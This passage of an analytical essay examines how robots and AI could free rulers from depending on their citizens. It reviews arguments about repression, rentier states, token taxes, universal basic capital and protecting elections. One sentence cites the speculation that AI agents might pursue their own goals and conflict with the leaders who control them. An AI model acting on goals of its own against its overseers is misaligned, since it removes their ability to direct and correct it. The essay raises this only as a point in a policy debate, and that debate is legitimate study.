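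*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, argues that robots could end states' remaining dependence on their citizens. Popular governments have had an advantage in war because their people were willing to pay for weapons and use them. The essay suggests that states may soon be able to produce weapons without popular support, and that robots will follow orders human soldiers would refuse. It compares the robots to police from another ethnic group, whom rulers have long used because such police have little sympathy for the local population. Bahrain's foreign recruits are a recent example.

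Critics of the essay reply that defeating an army is much easier than governing the people who remain. Insurgents can sabotage roads, mines and power lines, and a modern economy produces little when its workers won't cooperate. On this view, robots are no better than riflemen at making a government legitimate, so a ruler still needs consent unless he is willing to kill people or drive them out. Supporters answer that consent matters less if wealth comes from mines and automated factories, which robots could guard. They also say that many modern wars aim to destroy an enemy's weapons rather than occupy the country.

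How a ruler treats the population depends largely on whether he needs it to produce anything. An occupier who wants taxes from a working city needs its residents to stay. In the Scottish Highlands, landlords who could earn more from sheep evicted people instead of trying to win them over. Robots that could guard a mine but not run a city would therefore be most dangerous where the mine supplied most of the ruler's income.

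New weapons could also help rebels. Goldstein and Salib suggest that cheap and powerful weapons might give leaders more to fear from their citizens, and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems. But a few skilled saboteurs can't bargain on behalf of everyone else, and fear of them would give a government another reason to watch the whole population.

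### What no earlier state had

Every past state that stopped needing people for one purpose still needed them, or other people, for something else. Even the Gulf monarchies, which needed neither taxes nor much work from their citizens, had to import workers and some of their police. AI could weaken all these kinds of dependence within a few decades, so people who lost one source of leverage would be less likely to have another.

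Repression could also require very few people. In the earlier formula for its cost, *C* = *K* + (1 − *p*) × *L*, a machine that always obeyed would raise *p* to 1 and leave only the ordinary cost *K*. It would also protect a ruler from military officers, who have removed far more dictators than crowds have. Goldstein and Salib object that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with leaders. That could restrain a ruler, but it might not protect citizens. Egypt's army also had its own goals, and it abandoned a president without protecting the people who had protested against him.

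The state could be far richer than any before it, which would make generosity cheaper. A government with an income of 100 that spends 30 on its citizens gives up 30 per cent of its income. If its income rose to 1,000, the same spending would take only 3 per cent. Evidence from the Gulf suggests that rulers with money to spare often provide generous services, but money has not made them more willing to share power. Extra income would also make surveillance and robot police easier to afford.

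### Proposals to keep states tied to citizens

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small units of text that language models read and write, and companies often charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill and would go to the government of the country where the customer used the model. It would apply only to final consumers, so a business buying AI from another business would not pay it. Countries without AI companies could still raise money this way, even if the profits went abroad.

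Collecting the tax would be difficult. Irwin and colleagues want the companies that run the computers to check how many tokens a model uses. Standard charges would apply when the count is unreliable, and the model itself would be inspected as a last resort. They admit that only the inspections would work now, and that a firm could avoid the system by running its own model. The United States might also object. It has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and in 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks.

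A token tax would raise money without giving most taxpayers much leverage. The government would collect it from a few large companies, and consumers would pay it through higher prices, much as English drinkers paid the excise on beer. If people lived on government payments, the state would also be taxing money it had paid out. A citizen who received £20,000 a year and spent £2,000 on AI would return £200 in tax. Irwin and colleagues support the tax partly by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of those two countries' citizens. Their argument for acting early, while governments still need people's support, is better.

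Other proposals would spread ownership of the machines. Boix discusses "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a fixed sum of capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a version that gives each citizen a share in productive assets. Goldstein and Salib think redistribution would also broaden ownership, so that the state would again depend on many taxpayers.

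Ownership gives people leverage only if they can withhold what they own. Under Boix's plan, people could spend the returns but not the capital, which would stop them from wasting the capital but also from taking it elsewhere. Alaska shows how insecure a share in public wealth can be. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Despite voters' anger, later governors have struggled to restore the full amount. Like pensions, a universal share would probably depend more on its owners being politically active than on the state needing them.

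The Intelligence Curse proposes keeping people economically useful by building technology that makes them more productive and helps them compete with large companies. This would preserve the kind of leverage workers and merchants have had. But it also cites research arguing that states must adopt arrangements that let them compete with other states. If human workers added nothing that machines couldn't supply more cheaply, a country that kept them in their jobs would fall behind countries that didn't.

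If citizens have to rely more on their votes to influence the state, the rules for elections need protection too. Boix recommends limits on corporate campaign donations, strong competition law and independent bodies to supervise how states use personal data. Goldstein and Salib worry that anyone who could afford enough computing power might create millions of AI voters, so they suggest denying the vote to systems that merely carry out their owners' wishes. These measures would do little to stop a leader whose machines let him ignore the courts. Laws could require humans to authorise arrests and the use of force, which would preserve some chance that officials would refuse, but they would need control over the machines to enforce a refusal.
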